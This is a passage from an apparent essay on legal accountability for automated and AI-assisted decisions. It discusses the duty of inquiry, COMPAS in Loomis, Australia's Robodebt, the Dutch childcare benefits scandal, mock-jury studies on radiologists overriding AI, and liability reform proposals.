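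Homelessness decisions are a good test of Huq's argument, because English councils already have a statutory duty to investigate each application. Suppose a man with epilepsy is sleeping in his car, and a tool rates his vulnerability as low. The council may owe him housing if he is vulnerable, so an officer should ask his doctor how his seizures would affect him on the street. On Huq's argument, the council should also find out whether the tool can assess people with epilepsy, and whether it predicts vulnerability or only what earlier officers decided. If those officers often underestimated the effects of epilepsy, the low rating could repeat their mistake.

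The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* similarly applies the duty to a tool's data, warning councils that they may struggle in court if they can't explain the source or quality of key inputs. In *How AI could rewrite homelessness law*, Bains, a housing solicitor who acts for both landlords and tenants, wants councils to state how they keep responsibility when they use AI, so that they can't hide errors behind a "black box".

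### How much inquiry is enough

The courts don't require a perfect investigation. The High Court's judgment in *Plantagenet Alliance Ltd -v- The Secretary of State for Justice & Others* (2014) sets out the main limits on what they do require. Distant relatives of Richard III argued that the government should have consulted more widely about where to rebury him, and lost.

The High Court explained that a public body need take only reasonable steps to inform itself and can largely choose how to do so. Judges should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, not just because more inquiries would have been sensible. Lawyers call this the *Wednesbury* standard, after an earlier case. But the more discretion an authority has, the more important it is to have all the relevant material.

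The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI. According to Huq, Craig thinks the duty should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where it threatens fundamental rights. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because an authority that relies heavily on a tool can't decide rationally without knowing whether the tool works.

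The existing standard and Craig's stricter review would probably give the same result for an office that never tested its tool. They could differ if the office had read the developer's study but hadn't tested the tool on ordinary claims. In the study, 47 per cent of flags on a suspicious batch of claims were right, but on ordinary claims only 14 per cent are. Under the existing standard, the office could argue that it had made some inquiries and that more would have been desirable but not required. Craig's review would make that defence harder, and it seems preferable when the office knows far more about the tool than the claimant can.

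*Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* describes the existing duty of inquiry as a routine ground of challenge that has succeeded in cases about planning, homelessness, asylum housing and tax. But successful claimants rarely get compensation, and a court that finds a decision unlawful usually sends it back to the authority, which may make better inquiries and reach the same decision.

The closest English precedent for an inquiry into a tool rests on a separate duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect different groups. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal found that the police had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had withheld details of its training data for commercial reasons. The court thought that understandable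 but held that it didn't release the police from their own duty. An officer checked each match before anyone acted on it, but the court didn't accept that as a substitute for investigating the software.

Lord Sales has suggested that the *Tameside* duty could also include a reasonable examination of a tool's risk of bias. If there are signs of a systemic problem, he would consider requiring the authority to explain how the tool works and what results it produces. This would help claimants, who normally have at most three months to bring a challenge and may spend most of that time finding out that a tool was involved.

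Sales also discusses an older rule against "fettering" discretion. An official with discretion can follow a policy but must not refuse to consider an unusual case. If an office limited its officer to ten overrides a day, it would have trouble defending the eleventh wrong demand of the day, because she would have had to send it whatever the claimant told her.

### Risk scores in sentencing

The best-known American ruling on a secret risk score is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three of its risk scales.

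The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret. He also objected that the score described groups of offenders and took account of his sex. A defence expert testified that the judge couldn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

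The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use COMPAS scores. A score can't determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a score must include a warning that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups, that some studies have raised concerns about racial disparities, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its developers didn't design it for sentencing.

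These warnings give judges some of the information they need to interpret a score, but a paragraph of warnings may have little effect, since the physicians in Pakistan still followed wrong recommendations after 20 hours of training in AI. The requirement for independent reasons is also easy to meet, because a judge can nearly always point to the crime and the defendant's record.

In this case those reasons weren't fully independent of the score. COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, and the report listed facts such as Loomis's 12 previous arrests. The judge later explained that Loomis's history suggested he would do badly under supervision and that the high score "reinforced" this. If the score came mostly from the same history, the judge counted some of the evidence twice, as Agarwal's radiologists did.

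The judge also said that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without the score, and the higher court accepted this. He may have been right, but his statement is weak evidence even if it was sincere, because the analysts who worked with Claude Code seldom mentioned it when they explained choices it had influenced. His statement would have been more convincing if he had chosen a sentence before he saw the score.

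Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the higher court's judges had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," but it had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief. In the Bridges case in Wales, a company's secrecy left the police unable to show that they had met their duty. The Wisconsin court instead included Northpointe's secrecy among the warnings attached to the score.

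### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a much simpler calculation but did far more damage. Centrelink, the national welfare agency, paid benefits according to what people earned each fortnight, while the tax office held annual earnings figures from employers. For years Centrelink's computers had compared the two, and officers had investigated some of the discrepancies, about 20,000 cases a year, often by asking claimants or employers for payslips.

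From 2015, and on a large scale from 2016, the government automated most of that work. The computer divided a person's annual earnings by 26 and used the result as their earnings for every fortnight. A student might claim benefits for half the year, truthfully reporting no earnings, then find a job, stop claiming, and earn A$1,000 a fortnight for the other half. The computer would spread her annual earnings of A$13,000 evenly, at A$500 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight she was on benefits.

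A letter asked her to confirm the annual figure or supply other evidence, sometimes from jobs she had left years before. If she didn't reply, the system used the average to calculate a debt. It could do the same if she confirmed the annual figure, even though that figure was correct. It often added a 10 per cent penalty. No officer had to check the claim first. At its peak, the scheme sent out about 20,000 letters a week.

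Before Robodebt, a discrepancy served as decision support because it gave an officer a reason to investigate. Robodebt treated the discrepancy as proof of a debt. Bringing officers back would not have been enough if they had applied the same income averaging, because the law required the person's actual fortnightly income. But an officer who phoned a student's employer, for example, would have found out when she started work.

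Several people had warned the government. In 2014 its own lawyers advised that averaging didn't comply with social security law. From 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average couldn't prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, other claimants couldn't cite them. Colleen Taylor, an officer who worked on the scheme, also told senior managers that the debts were wrong.

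The government conceded that Deanna Amato's debt was unlawful only in November 2019, when the Federal Court was about to hear her case. Sales has asked what a court should do when one successful claim implies that an authority has made thousands of other unlawful decisions. In Australia, the government repaid about A$750 million to hundreds of thousands of people and added A$112 million to settle a class action. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

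A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel witnesses, reported in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She heard evidence from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. She found that officials had misled the national ombudsman when he investigated.

Holmes's finding about Scott Morrison closely resembles the *Tameside* ruling. Morrison was the social services minister in early 2015 and later became prime minister. Officials first told him the scheme would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet said it wouldn't. Holmes found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the advice had changed. Morrison rejected her findings.

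In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the civil service's code of conduct 97 times. It named two former department heads, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, but could not penalise them because they had left the service. Officials still in the service received penalties such as fines and demotions. In a sealed chapter of her report, Holmes had also referred people for possible civil or criminal action. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate six of these referrals, then reversed its decision in February 2025.

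Taxpayers therefore bore most of the financial cost, and a few senior officials lost their reputations. The inquiry placed most of the blame on the people who designed and defended the scheme, so the frontline staff didn't become a moral crumple zone. But it took a Royal Commission to establish who those designers and defenders were, eight years after the scheme began.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

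The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents even though it kept its human reviewers. It paid childcare benefit in advance and checked later whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013, after a benefit fraud by criminal gangs caused a political scandal, it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

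The highest-scoring applications went to an official for manual review. Amnesty International reports in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials weren't told why the model had given a high score. An official reading a parent's file couldn't see that her nationality had contributed to the score. The officials were in the same position as Herbert, the personnel manager who didn't know that a system had ranked April last because of her race and sex.

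The official then asked the parent for evidence such as contracts, invoices and proof that she had paid her share of the costs. Parents often had their payments stopped in the meantime. An official who knows only that a file is high-risk has a reason to look for a fault but doesn't know which one, so any missing signature may seem to confirm the suspicion.

Under the authority's strict reading of the law, a parent who couldn't prove that she had paid her full share lost the whole year's benefit. A shortfall of a few hundred euros could mean repaying more than €10,000. If the authority decided that a parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it also refused her an affordable repayment plan. Many families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes.

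Besides using the model to identify suspect parents, the authority investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to every parent who used them. A better explanation of the model's scores would therefore have prevented only part of the harm. It might have exposed the use of nationality sooner, but it wouldn't have changed the rule on repayment.

The courts also gave the parents little protection. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019 and later apologised. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, had written in 2017 that it had acted unlawfully towards one group of parents and should compensate them, but her managers did not act on her advice. The affair became public largely through the work of the parents' lawyer, two members of parliament and several journalists.

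In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021, but Mark Rutte, the prime minister, stayed on as caretaker and formed another government a year later. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection regulator fined it €2.75 million for unlawfully processing data about nationality and €3.7 million for keeping an illegal blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Each wronged parent was entitled to at least €30,000.

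A regulator's fine gives managers at a tax authority less reason to be careful than it would at a private company, because the money only moves from one part of the state to another. A government's resignation is a much heavier sanction, but voters can reverse it, and it doesn't show who approved the model or withheld the reasons for its scores. Ministers answered to parliament, but the officials who made those choices mostly had no forum, in Bovens's sense, to answer to.

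### Mock jurors and doctors who disagree with AI

A patient can sue a doctor for negligence, and in the US a jury may then decide whether the doctor took reasonable care. Few cases involving AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to read about a doctor who received treatment advice from an AI system. The system recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. In all four versions, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then judged how reasonable the doctor's decision had been.

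When the AI system recommended standard care, participants judged a doctor who followed it more favourably than one who didn't. When it recommended unusual care, a doctor who rejected it and gave standard care got no similar benefit. This was good news for doctors who wanted to use AI, since lawyers had worried that following unusual advice would be especially risky. But the study had no comparison group without AI, so it couldn't show whether agreeing with the system protected doctors or disagreeing with it counted against them.

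In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), 1,334 participants read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some learned that an AI system had also missed it, others that the AI had found it. Two further groups also learned how often the AI was wrong.

| What participants learned | Sided against the radiologist, brain bleed | Sided against the radiologist, lung cancer |
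|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its positive findings are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist disagreed with a correct AI, the share of people who sided against the radiologist was 17 percentage points higher for the brain bleed and 14 points higher for the cancer than when no AI was used. When the radiologist agreed with an AI that was also wrong, the share was not clearly different from the share with no AI. A hospital that buys such a tool may therefore increase its radiologists' legal risk without giving them much protection. In November 2026, Axios covered research on this risk under the headline "Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy".

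This gives doctors a reason to follow the tool even when they think it is wrong. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans, and half the flags are false. One radiologist accepts them all and orders 50 unnecessary follow-up tests, and probably nobody sues her. Another dismisses 50 flags and is right about 48, sparing those patients a needless test. The other two patients may sue, and a jury would hear that the AI had flagged what she missed. The second radiologist is more useful to her patients but takes the greater legal risk.

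A jury also sees a biased sample of overrides. It hears about the two mistakes but not the 48 good decisions, because patients who avoid an unnecessary test have no reason to sue. In the brain bleed case, telling participants about false alarms removed the whole penalty for disagreeing. In the cancer case, the reduction was small enough to be due to chance. A hospital that wants its doctors to use their judgment should therefore record how often the tool is wrong and how often their overrides are right, so that it can show a court.

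These experiments are a rough guide to real verdicts. Participants read a short summary alone, whereas jurors hear expert witnesses for both sides, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case with each other. An expert could explain why the AI's finding had looked like a false alarm. Most malpractice claims end before trial, although lawyers' predictions of what a jury would do can affect a settlement. In England, judges decide negligence claims against doctors without a jury, and they usually ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way. Even if real juries would decide differently, a radiologist who reads the headline result may accept more of the AI's flags.

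### Proposals to move responsibility

The cross-party Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argues that existing UK law gives large developers far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have less power and money and are less able to identify risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever can best prevent the harm, and calls for an AI Bill and a new regulator.

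That principle sounds right, but it doesn't always make the developer responsible. A developer knows the training data and can test the tool on thousands of cases, but the benefits office chose the threshold, the daily quota and what the officer sees on her screen. Each should answer for the parts it controls. The proposal would also have done little about Robodebt or the Dutch affair, where the state both designed and used the system.

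The UK Human Rights Blog's *Law Pod UK latest episode* (2026) points out that most British patients have no contract with anyone for their treatment, because the National Health Service provides it. To have a claim, a patient must therefore show that the hospital or the developer owed her a duty and broke it. A contract between the two may then help to settle how much each pays.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that explains how English law applies to new technology, has published a legal statement on harms caused by AI. It starts from the position that an AI system isn't a legal person and so can't be liable. The ordinary law of negligence applies to the people and companies that build, supply and use the system. The statement isn't binding and doesn't shift responsibility from one group to another.

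The EU has gone further for physical injuries. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a developer that wasn't careless can still be liable for a defective tool. This would help a patient injured because of a faulty diagnostic tool, but not the warehouse worker seeking to recover her £300, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

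Financial regulators have concentrated on senior managers. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggest that overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. Each senior manager at a British bank already has a written statement of her responsibilities. Regulators can penalise her if the bank breaks the rules in her area and she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

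In 2023 a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that a supplier was ready for the bank's 2018 move to a new computer system. After the move, many customers couldn't use their accounts. Abarca needed better evidence of the supplier's readiness than its own assurances, although he didn't need to understand every line of the software.

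A benefits office could adopt the same arrangement by naming one manager who must approve the tool before launch. Unlike the officer, she could change the threshold, the screen and the quota, or refuse to use the tool. An auditor or tribunal would need the power to ask what she had read before signing, because her signature would mean little if nobody ever checked.
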